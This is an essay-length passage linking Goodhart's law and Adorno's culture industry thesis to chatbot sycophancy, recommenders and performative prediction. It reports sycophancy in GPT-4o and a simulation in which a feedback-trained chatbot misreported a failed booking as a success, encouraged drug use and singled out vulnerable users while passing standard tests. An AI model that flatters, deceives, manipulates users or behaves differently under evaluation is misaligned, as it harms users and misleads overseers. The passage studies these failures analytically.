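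Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data probably made the shift worse. This account is more cautious than the popular one, which blames the thumbs-up button alone.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the favourable results over the expert testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to the Times.

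The trial with users was a poor check on the training because it relied on much the same evidence. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If a model has learned to win quick approval, a trial that measures quick approval will make it look improved.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries add details that OpenAI's accounts leave out. Four employees told them that the chosen version, called HH internally, stood out in the trial because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. If so, OpenAI trained the model partly on approval and selected it for release partly because it increased engagement. Three employees also described a Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts may refer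 to different people or different stages, but they differ on how clearly the company understood the problem before the release.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the Times reports that the restored version, from late March, was one of them.

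The complaints show that people do not always enjoy flattery. They may like it in one answer but find it irritating after twenty, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Alternatively, the people who complained publicly may have had different tastes from the people in the trial.

### Training on users' feedback alone

OpenAI combined users' ratings with other signals. Half a year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had simulated what could happen when a chatbot learns mainly from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what these users liked and less of what they disliked.

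In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and the user could not see the error. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the failure, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

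Most real people would not reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from cues in their background and encouraged only them, while treating the other 98 per cent properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to training barely changed the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

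The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the rules that made some of them reward harm. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained this way can single out a small group of users, but not how many real people would give such feedback or whether any company's chatbot does this. It also shows why training on users' thumbs-ups carries a risk that training on paid raters' choices mostly does not, because a chatbot can learn a good deal about a user from the conversation but usually has no information about the rater.

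### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

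Then 2,405 Americans took part in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read an answer that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table compares people who received sycophantic answers with those who received non-sycophantic ones.

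| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to apologize or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, human-like or machine-like style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, answer credited to a human or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a machine-like style nor a label naming an AI as the author significantly changed these effects, so a warning label might not help much.

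Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbot. In the first and third experiments in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more likely to expect to use the model again for similar questions. Their trust in it was 6 to 9 per cent higher. Participants described the flattering and critical chatbots as objective and fair about equally often, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery.

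In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They didn't test a balanced adviser, which might have scored as well as the version that took the user's side. Nobody knew who had been at fault either, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The other two experiments avoid this second problem because they used quarrels in which Reddit users had already judged the person to be wrong.

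The ratings also measure approval and intention after a single session. People who plan to return may not, and they may change their minds about the chatbot if they lose a friend after following its advice. Within that limit, they are good evidence for the gap that Goodhart's law describes, because people rated advice higher when it left them less willing to repair a relationship.

### What has changed since

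After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the trial figures look good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that outside experts considered it safer.

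Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to the Times, Turley told employees in October that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced greater competitive pressure than ever. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a "friendly" or "candid" personality. Even when a company has identified the flaw in its measure, correcting it can hurt the business if users prefer the flawed product.

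The 11-model comparison dates from March to August 2025 and is already out of date as a ranking of products. The Meta researchers' 2026 study tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. It focused on the chatbot's knowledge of its user, a feature that has become common. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased it, even when that person was not the user. Long passages of neutral analysis reduced it slightly, so the extra agreement came from the personal content, not the length of the text.

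Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that training can make a model sycophantic even if people don't prefer sycophantic answers. They had an AI judge grade a small model's answers for qualities most people would want in a chatbot, such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 rounds of training, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the judge's instructions played those qualities down. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

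## Sameness under personalization

Adorno thought that standardized products could look different from one another. *On Popular Music*, a 1941 essay he wrote with help from George Simpson, argues that popular songs needed surface differences because they were so alike underneath. His theory of standardized culture may therefore still apply to streaming services and chatbots, even though they give each user a different playlist or answer, while a 1940s radio station sent every listener the same song.

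### What makes a song standardized

"On Popular Music" is about the hits of its day, most of which came from Tin Pan Alley, the New York song-publishing trade. Carone argues in *A face historica de "On Popular Music"* that its publishers standardized the songs and that constant radio promotion made them popular.

Adorno began with the best-known rules for hit songs, a 32-bar chorus and a melody spanning no more than an octave and one note. Songs also came in set types, such as songs about mothers, songs about home and laments for a lost girl. Most important to him, each part of a hit had to begin and end with the standard harmonies, which meant that, in his words, "complications have no consequences" in between.

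Adorno considered music standardized if its parts could be swapped with those of other pieces. A composer could replace the opening of one chorus with that of countless others, and the music would make just as much sense, because listeners supplied the framework from memory. In Beethoven's "Appassionata" sonata, by contrast, the return of the opening material gets its force from the outburst before it, so a performance that started at the return would lose the effect.

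Standardized music can be complex. Adorno thought that hits such as "Deep Purple" had melodies harder to follow than most of Haydn's, and that Tin Pan Alley composers used more kinds of chords than classical composers did.

Minuets and scherzos also follow fixed schemes, an apparent objection to the distinction that Adorno answered with the scherzo of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Beethoven kept the outline of the old minuet but gave it a function it has in no other piece. The whole movement prepares for the finale, and he scored the repeat so differently that it sounds like a shadow of the first statement.

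Researchers could test Adorno's claim that popular songs have interchangeable parts by splicing the middle section of one song into another, doing the same with two sonatas, and asking listeners which results sounded wrong. Adorno ran no such experiment. He also excluded bad serious music, which he admitted might be as mechanical as any hit, so he was comparing Beethoven with the average popular song.

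Adorno thought average hits were so alike that listeners would struggle to remember any one of them, and that this explained "plugging", the trade's word for playing a song over and over until it succeeded. The similarity also led publishers to want a new song to be both fundamentally the same as the current hits, so that it sold without effort, and fundamentally different from them, so that people could tell it apart. They usually settled for a conventional song with one trademark, such as an odd rhythm or an unusual chord. Adorno believed any song that met these minimum requirements could become a success with enough support from bands, radio and films.

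### Variety that hides the pattern

The essay defines pseudo-individualization as giving mass-produced culture "the halo of free choice". Adorno's main example was improvisation in jazz. He accepted that musicians still improvised, but thought the harmonic and metrical scheme left them very little room. He heard the "break" of early jazz, a short passage for a soloist, as only an ornamented version of the closing formula that the scheme required at that point. Similarly, he thought listeners enjoyed the jolt of a daring wrong note and mentally corrected it to the expected one.

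Labels could also make similar music seem different. Fans of the period chose between "swing" and "sweet" music, or between the bands of Benny Goodman and Guy Lombardo, although Adorno considered the material basically identical. He compared popular music to "a multiple-choice questionnaire". The choice also discouraged indifference, since anyone who wanted to keep listening had to prefer one style.

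In the culture industry chapter, Adorno and Horkheimer applied the idea to people by comparing a film star's distinguishing feature, such as a curl of hair over one eye, to the differences of fractions of a millimetre between Yale locks. The comparison is less damning than they intended. Those fractions decide whose key opens the door, so a tiny difference can matter a great deal to the person who relies on it.

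Pseudo-individualization involves two claims: that products share a pattern, and that their visible differences keep people from noticing or minding it. A critic who decides which differences are superficial only after seeing the products can dismiss any amount of variety. To test the idea, a researcher has to say in advance which features count as the pattern.

Adorno was similarly suspicious of audience reactions. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, he disagreed with his colleagues on the radio project about the spontaneity of listeners' responses, which he thought had been conditioned beforehand.

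### Why songs are not like cars

In "Adorno Meets the Cadillacs", the philosopher Bernard Gendron objected to the comparison between songs and manufactured goods. A car factory needs standard parts because workers have to assemble every car from them, but a song is composed and recorded only once. Each copy then costs the same to press whether or not the song follows a formula, so cheap mass production cannot explain why songs resemble each other. *Torn Halves of an Integral Freedom* (Wilke, 2020) places Gendron's article in a newer kind of criticism that tries to combine cultural critique with the pleasures of entertainment.

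Adorno had already accepted the economic point. In his 1941 essay, he wrote that composing hits remained a handicraft and that ignoring the standard patterns would not have raised production costs. He concluded that the reasons for standardizing songs must be "very different" from the reasons for standardizing cars and breakfast foods. The objection does count against anyone who treats the factory as more than a metaphor, a reading the culture industry chapter sometimes encourages.

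Adorno argued that popular songs became alike because hundreds of others imitated each hit, and the most successful patterns became standards through competition. A few large agencies then took over those standards and refused to promote material that broke them. The patterns "froze", in his word, because the agencies controlled promotion and had no need to look for new ones.

A streaming or video platform accepts almost anything that people upload, so it does not exclude unusual work as Adorno's agencies did. It can still promote a narrow range of work if its ranking favours items that resemble earlier successes, and creators who notice this have a reason to copy those successes. That would resemble the competitive stage in Adorno's history more than the frozen one. Fashions could spread fast and look much alike, but they might also disappear quickly without an agency to enforce last year's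 pattern.

### Whether Adorno misheard jazz

Jazz historians think Adorno was wrong about jazz, his main example. Robinson's *The jazz essays of Theodor Adorno* (1994) reports that many people find the essays acutely embarrassing, and quotes Eric Hobsbawm's view that they include "some of the stupidest pages ever written about jazz". Witkin writes in *Why Did Adorno "Hate" Jazz?* (2000) that Adorno rejected every claim admirers made for the music, even that it had black origins.

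Adorno and Joachim-Ernst Behrendt debated jazz in *Pro and contra Jazz* (1953). Behrendt considered it the most original musical achievement of the twentieth century and stressed how demanding its improvised structures were. Adorno found it conventional and conformist.

*Theodor Adorno's critique of jazz in the light of history* defends Adorno on the grounds that he was writing about the music he knew from Germany's Weimar Republic, before jazz changed profoundly in the second half of the twentieth century. That may excuse his early essays, which he later distanced himself from, admitting his ignorance. It is a weaker defence of the later ones. As van der Aa points out in *According to Adorno*, Adorno spent more than ten years in the United States and reviewed two books on jazz, then repeated his earlier judgement in a new essay in 1953.

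*Adorno and the political economy of communication* argues that the bad reputation of Adorno's jazz essays should not decide what people think of his wider critique. This is reasonable because the substitution test and the account of plugging do not depend on jazz. But applying the concept of pseudo-individualization requires telling trivial differences from important ones, and Adorno seems to have done this badly with jazz. People who dislike a kind of music often say that it all sounds the same. Anyone who says that a feed's videos or a genre's plots are all alike could be making the same mistake.

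### Doing the customer's sorting

The culture industry chapter draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind has to connect what the senses deliver with general concepts. To recognize a barking shape as a dog, for instance, a person needs a rule, which Kant called a schema, that links the shape to the concept of a dog. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that the industry's "prime service to the customer is to do his schematizing for him". In their account, producers had already classified everything, so the viewer of a film knew from the start who would be rewarded, punished or forgotten.

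Schematization sorts experience, unlike dividing the public into income groups, which sorts customers. Selecting a film for a viewer does not interpret it for her, but listing it under "heart-warming family comedies" begins to, because she learns what she is supposed to feel before she has watched anything. A chatbot that summarizes a novel and explains its theme does much more of the interpretation for the reader.

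In *The Culture Industry in the Algorithmic Age*, Mao (2026) argues that schematization has moved from the content of culture to the technology that delivers it. He draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who distinguished three kinds of memory. The first retains the notes of a melody that have just passed, which lets a listener follow it, and the second recalls the tune later. Stiegler added a third kind, which people store outside themselves, as in a recording that repeats a performance exactly. He thought cinema and broadcasting used this stored memory to put millions of people's attention on the same schedule.

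In Mao's account, platforms no longer need everyone to watch together. They record what each person does, break the person down into pieces of data, and use predictions to decide what she sees and when. The common pattern is the rhythm of prompt and immediate response, which leaves little time for reflection. Two people can share this rhythm without ever seeing the same video.

Mao's argument is theoretical. He illustrates it with TikTok's recommendations and with Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to aim political messages at particular personality types, but he reports no measurements of his own. Most of the argument concerns platforms that succeed in steering people, so it is not about proxy failure. The exception is an idea he takes from the scholar Antoinette Rouvroy, that a profile is a "statistical double" that affects a person's opportunities even though it does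 not match the person. In this case the profile is a proxy for the person, and a more accurate one would remove some of the harm, though Rouvroy would still object to what profiling does to public life.

### Other accounts of an algorithmic culture industry

The media theorist Lev Manovich took up the 1944 chapter a decade earlier and drew a much milder conclusion. In *100 billion rows per second* (2016), he gives the name "media analytics" to the automatic analysis of every item in a cultural industry and everything its users do, and calls it a new stage in media history. His evidence comes from company examples, such as the software behind Spotify, which had analysed nearly 37 million songs by then. He also observes that private conversation was not part of the culture industry in the 1940s, but social networks now organize it.

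Manovich declines to criticize any of this. He considers the techniques neutral, because researchers looking for cancer treatments use the same ones, and he notes that nobody had yet studied the cultural effects systematically. Adorno and Horkheimer could have agreed that the techniques are neutral, since they blamed economic power, not technology, for the industry's products. Manovich describes how a newer culture industry operates, but he reports neither sameness nor proxy failure, so he doesn't show that Adorno and Horkheimer's complaint applies to it.

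Zuin and Zuin (2018) argue in *A indústria cultural algorítmica na era da Internet das Coisas* that the old culture industry sold mass-produced goods as though each expressed the buyer's own character, and that platforms have revived this practice as "algorithmically massified personalization". In one of their examples, a Google user feels singled out by a birthday greeting on the search page, although software produced it from his data. They also argue that people feel they are acting on their own wishes when they search, although the results have been arranged in advance.

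Zuin and Zuin offer these as illustrations and do not compare what different people find. A birthday greeting can be automatic without being false, since it really is that user's birthday. Part of their argument restates proxy failure. They worry about teachers who take the first ten search results as true, even though Google's original ranking method measured a page's importance by the links to it. Those teachers are treating popularity as accuracy, a problem that a better ranking could reduce.

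Carrasco-Campos (2025), in *Capitalismo de plataformas y cultura administrada*, argues that genres, formats and content have become highly homogeneous, and that platforms now disguise this sameness by differentiating access, dividing users into segments and adapting the selection to each. On this view, platforms appear to personalize culture but are preparing users for the market. He also regards styles that seem to break the rules, such as deliberately crude or absurd posts, as transgression turned into a recognizable format.

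This version doesn't reduce to proxy failure, because the platform may be achieving what its owners want. But Carrasco-Campos offers no data on how homogeneous the content is, and he treats the culture industry as a critical category rather than a unit of empirical analysis. If crude and polished videos both confirm the theory, it is hard to know what content would count against it.

In *Algorithmic personalization and standardization*, Taneri Ersoy (2026) analysed the synopses of 31 popular Korean romantic comedies on Netflix Turkey. The series had a similar structure built on love, family relationships and differences of social status. She concludes that the promise of personal choice hides how uniform the available content is.

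The series do have these similarities, but any 31 romantic comedies probably would. Synopses also leave out dialogue, pacing and performance, where series with the same plot may differ most. The study shows that the genre has conventions, but it doesn't test what personalization adds or address proxy failure. A fairer test would compare these series with Korean romantic comedies made before Netflix entered the market, or compare many users' home screens across all genres.

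David Berry's *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* is the only one of these works to concentrate on generative AI. Berry describes people who use software to produce endless variations of background music, then stream it from fake accounts to collect payments from services such as Spotify. He cites an estimate that up to 10 per cent of all streams in 2021 may have been artificial. In a footnote, he writes that such systems estrange people from cultural production as well as from their labour, and that this alienation, unlike pseudo-individualization, is infrastructural.

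The vocabulary of the culture industry thesis adds very little to an account of streaming fraud. A stream is a proxy for a person listening, and fraudsters raise the number of streams without adding listeners, which is an adversarial Goodhart effect. The same is true of Berry's worry that fake engagement distorts audience figures and that creators then adapt their work to them. His evidence, which also includes Meta's removal of more than a billion fake accounts in a quarter, shows that fake activity is common, but not how much it has changed music or writing.

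### Three things that "sameness" can mean

People who say that algorithms make culture more uniform may mean that each person sees a narrower range, that different people see the same things, or that creators make fewer kinds of thing. The table shows how some of these can happen without the others, using an invented case with two listeners, Ana and Ben.

| Situation | Genres each listener hears | Overlap between Ana and Ben | Song patterns that musicians use |
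|---|---|---|---|
| Both hear one mixed radio programme | 4 | 100% | 8 |
| Ana's feed is all folk and Ben's is all metal | 1 | 0% | 8 |
| Same feeds, but musicians copy the two patterns that rank best | 1 | 0% | 2 |

Moving from radio to feeds narrows what each listener hears and makes the two listeners less alike. Neither change affects what musicians produce. In the last row, the musicians have converged on two patterns, but Ana and Ben would each say they have nothing in common with the other's music.

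Testing the culture industry thesis requires evidence about what creators make. Researchers have to count patterns in how works are constructed, because Adorno expected titles and genres to vary on the surface. Overlap between users matters much less. Adorno and Horkheimer described an industry that gave each group its own products, so differences between people's feeds would not refute them. A narrow feed would not confirm the thesis either, since an enthusiast with a record collection can also listen to a narrow range of music.

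The thesis also implies a comparison over time or between systems. Folk songs have always had conventions, so to support the thesis, a study must show that the conventions of music in a feed are stricter than those of earlier music, or of music that people discover by other means.

### Evidence from recommender systems

Much of the research on recommenders measures the first two kinds of sameness. In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt published an influential simulation of a recommender that learns from choices its own earlier recommendations have influenced. The simulated users became more alike than their preferences justified, with no benefit to them. The researchers had set those preferences themselves, so they could measure this effect directly, which nobody can do with real people. For the same reason, the result depends on how they designed the users.

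The simulation models proxy failure as well as sameness. The system treats clicks as evidence of taste, but clicks also depend on what the system displayed. Film studios had the same problem with box-office figures.

In a 2020 study, Ashton Anderson and colleagues, some of them at Spotify, measured how varied each user's music listening was. People heard a narrower range of music through recommendations than when they chose for themselves, and users whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on recommendations. These are correlations, and people may turn to recommendations when they already want more of the same. Users with varied listening were also more likely to subscribe and to stay, so a streaming company has some reason to want its users to listen widely.

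In a randomized experiment on Spotify, also published in 2020, David Holtz and colleagues found that personalized podcast recommendations led users to listen to more podcasts. Each user's listening became less varied, but differences between users grew. The result counts against the idea that personalized feeds must make everyone's listening alike, though the experiment covered only one kind of recommendation for one kind of product.

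More recent evidence from TikTok also concerns what a single user sees. Mao cites a 2025 study by Fabian Baumann and colleagues, who created automated accounts with assigned interests and recorded what the app showed them. Each account's feed quickly filled with videos that matched its interests, usually within the first 200 videos, and gradually became less varied after that. Unlike an automated account, a real person might have grown bored and interrupted this process by skipping videos.

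None of these studies establishes whether recommenders lead creators to make more uniform work, which is the evidence the thesis most needs. For production to change, musicians and film-makers would have to see what ranks well and adapt to it. Researchers could test for this by comparing the structure of songs before and after a service changed its ranking. They could choose the features beforehand, such as the length of the introduction or the position of the first chorus, and use music that people buy mainly at concerts as a comparison.

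### Evidence from language models

Language models generate the content they deliver, so researchers can measure its variety directly, without waiting for creators to respond. The best-known result comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Although these requests have many good answers, a single model tended to repeat itself when asked the same thing again, and models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers.

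In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. A user who switched to another company's chatbot for a new idea would often have received the same one again.

Competing companies' models give answers that appear to be written for the person who asked but contain much the same ideas. This is closer to Adorno and Horkheimer's account than anything in the research on feeds. Companies train their models on overlapping text, and approval training can make a model favour the answers that most raters like, so the sameness need not come from a central authority or a shared commercial formula. Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which answer was better. Training on those scores does little to preserve the answers that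 a minority prefers.

Three qualifications limit what the result can show:

- Many people asked for a metaphor about time would also mention a river. The comparison that matters is with answers from the same number of different people, not with an ideal of perfect originality.
- The researchers measured similarity with software that compares the meanings of texts. It can group two sentences that a poet would consider quite different, much as Adorno grouped jazz solos.
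- The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the requests came without a personal history. A current chatbot that remembers its user may vary its answers more, although personal details could also change the surface of an answer and leave the idea alone.

Text that people write with a chatbot's help may matter more than text the chatbot writes alone. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative and better written on average, and the less creative writers gained the most. Those stories also resembled one another more than the unaided stories did.

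A company that scored each story separately would have recorded the improvement but missed the resemblance, which a reader would have noticed only after reading several stories. If the company also wanted a varied collection, its score left out something it valued, and Goodhart's law applies. If it only wanted to satisfy each writer, nothing went wrong by its own standard, because each writer had a better story.

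## Wants shaped by the system that measures them

The culture industry thesis is most likely to add something to Goodhart's law if systems change what their users want. A critic can then object to those wants even when the company's measure matches them exactly. Adorno and Horkheimer made this kind of claim when they located the industry's power in its "identification with a manufactured need, and not in simple contrast to it".

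Horkheimer and Adorno thought that work also helped create the need the culture industry serves. Amusement, they wrote, prolongs work, because people seek it to escape the factory or office and to recover the strength to go back. Someone who comes home exhausted wants a film that takes no effort to watch. Her taste for formulaic films may therefore start with her job, and the industry then caters to that taste and discourages any other.

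### Ten weeks of formula

Suppose an app gives a user one kind of story each week, either formulaic or demanding. At first, she values a week of formulaic stories at 5 and a week of demanding ones at 6. Each of her first two weeks of formulaic stories raises the first value by 1 and lowers the second by 1, after which they stay at 7 and 4. Weeks of demanding stories don't change either value.

If each week is valued by her tastes at the time, ten weeks of formulaic stories are worth 5 + 6 + (8 × 7) = 67, and ten weeks of demanding stories are worth 60. Using other tastes would change these totals.

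| Tastes used to judge | Ten weeks of formula | Ten weeks of demanding stories |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the time | 67 | 60 |
| Her original tastes | 50 | 60 |
| The tastes that formula leaves her with | 70 | 40 |

Now suppose the app can measure her satisfaction without error and chooses formula. Its records show 67, which is what she experienced, so there is no Goodhart effect. In the tenth week she would tell a researcher that she was glad, but judged by the tastes she had when she signed up, she lost 10 points.

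The arithmetic does not show that the app harmed her. The same numbers would fit a child who at first prefers television to swimming and, after two swimming lessons, prefers the pool. Hardly anyone would tell the swimming teacher to stop. Anyone who objects to the app but not to the teacher must therefore be relying on something other than the size and direction of the change in preference.

### Which tastes should a system serve?

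AI researchers usually represent a person's preferences with a reward function, a rule that scores each action the system might take. Standard methods keep this rule fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model it as depending on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can change.

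They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The ten-week example is ambiguous because her original tastes favour demanding stories and her later tastes favour formulaic ones. They say a system influences someone if her reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective gives an incentive to influence if every best way of pursuing it influences the person.

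In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who does not want to see them. The first one lowers the system's score by 100 points but turns Bob into a believer, and each later one raises the score by 100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The next table applies them to the ten-week example, assuming the user's tastes would have stayed at 5 and 6 without the app.

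| Objective | How it judges a plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each week by that week's tastes | Formula, 67 to 60 |
| Final reward | Every week by the tastes the plan leaves her with | Formula, 70 to 60 |
| Initial reward | Every week by the tastes she began with | Demanding, 60 to 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | Each week by the tastes she would have had without the app | Demanding, 60 to 50 |
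| Constrained real-time reward | By that week's tastes, but only among plans that do not influence her | Demanding, since formula is ruled out |
| Myopic reward | The coming week only | Demanding, 6 to 5 |
| Privileged reward | Every week by the tastes a designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Only plans no worse than having no app, by any tastes she could come to have | Depends on what she would do without the app |

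Several of these objectives protect her original tastes in this case, but each has a weakness in others. Initial reward preserves whatever tastes the company records first. If it surveys her in the third week, it will record 7 and 4, and formula will win 70 to 40 from then on. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial reward can also make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his first wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

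A myopic system cannot plan to change anybody's tastes for later gain, but it can still influence people by accident, and it ignores delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but makes people trust the site less later, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead. The danger of looking further ahead is that it can give a system a reason to change people's tastes. In the ten-week example, formula trails for two weeks, draws level at 18 points in the third and leads from the fourth, so a system has a reason to change her tastes if it plans four weeks ahead, but not if it plans only two. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough period will alter people's tastes if the altered tastes allow a higher average reward than the original ones did.

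The last objective in the table, which comes from the paper itself, accepts influence only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of tastes the person could reach. If the user would have read demanding stories anyway, only demanding stories pass, so the app can only give her what she would have read without it. If she would have read nothing, both plans pass, and the rule cannot choose between them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use, and that a neat solution may not exist.

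They also match some of these objectives to existing systems, with simplifications. Recommenders trained to maximize total engagement over time resemble real-time reward. Approval training for chatbots resembles final reward, since a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered her. X's published formula scores the predicted reactions to one post at a time, so it is closer to the myopic objective and creates no incentive to cultivate a taste.

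Alignment theory therefore already contains the central point of the manufactured-need argument, that satisfying people can be the wrong test if the system has changed them. Its version is more precise than the 1944 chapter's and doesn't depend on a theory of the entertainment business. But it lacks a way to distinguish the app from the swimming teacher. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that changing the story without changing the mathematics can reverse people's intuitions about which influence is acceptable. Their model also has no direct way to represent what people think about having their tastes changed, which may be what separates the two cases.

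### Predictions that make themselves true

A related theory describes software that changes the behaviour it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so defeat itself. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

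Suppose a platform predicts the chance *p* that a viewer will watch a certain documentary, and displays the documentary more prominently when the prediction is higher. Each viewer's actual chance of watching is 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If the platform starts by predicting 20 per cent, 32 per cent of viewers will watch. If it updates its prediction to 32 per cent, about 39 per cent will watch. After more rounds the prediction settles at 50 per cent, and half the viewers watch.

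At that point the prediction is "performatively stable", meaning that the data it generates give no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. An analyst who looked only at the records would see an accurate forecast of existing demand, but without the promotion, fewer than half as many people would have watched.

The stable prediction also has the highest average squared error of any prediction. If a viewer is scored 1 when she watches and 0 when she doesn't, the average squared difference between her score and the prediction *p* is 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*². This is 0.25 at the stable point and only 0.20 if the platform always predicts 0 or always predicts 1. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that this can happen in general. Predictions can agree with the outcomes they shape, pass every statistical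 check of that agreement, and still explain none of the variation in what people do.

A platform can therefore improve its predictions by discovering what people already do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, which they call steering. In the example, burying the documentary and promoting it to everyone reduce the error equally, but a company paid per view would promote it.

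This is a precise version of the vote that the industry itself inspired. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law because it doesn't require anyone to manipulate a measure. For example, when a navigation app sends everyone down the fastest road, the road becomes slow without anyone cheating.

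But performative prediction does not by itself imply a preference shift. The viewers in the example may care no more about documentaries than before and watch this one because it is at the top of the screen. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always gets the same response, however long it has been running, whereas a taste for formula builds up week by week. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions that add memory, so that responses can depend on what came before, and a theory of manufactured needs would have to use one of those.

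### Whether feeds change tastes

Feeds clearly change what people consume, but there is much less evidence that they change what people like. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, in which improvements to the recommender led people to better-matched titles and raised engagement. A change to the home screen can produce that result without changing anyone's tastes. To find out whether tastes had changed, Netflix would have to return both groups to the same recommender and see whether they still chose differently months later.

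Most research also examines only consumption, and the results conflict. According to the review in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), recommenders sometimes lead individuals to explore more widely while concentrating overall demand on fewer items, and sometimes narrow what individuals choose.

Predicted ratings can change the tastes people report. In experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people artificially high or low predicted ratings before they watched a television programme or read a joke. People who saw a high prediction gave a higher rating. A company that trains its recommender on such ratings is partly measuring the effect of its own earlier predictions. But a rating given minutes after seeing a prediction is weak evidence of a lasting change in what someone enjoys.

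Results on political opinion are mixed. The conservative shift among users who switched on X's ranking is the best evidence of a change that outlasts the feed, and it seems to have come about through the accounts they followed. Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced recommendations or increasingly one-sided ones. In their study, published in 2025, the recommendations affected what people watched but had little detectable effect on their policy opinions. The exposure was short, so the result is evidence against rapid changes in opinion but doesn't show what years of one-sided viewing might do.

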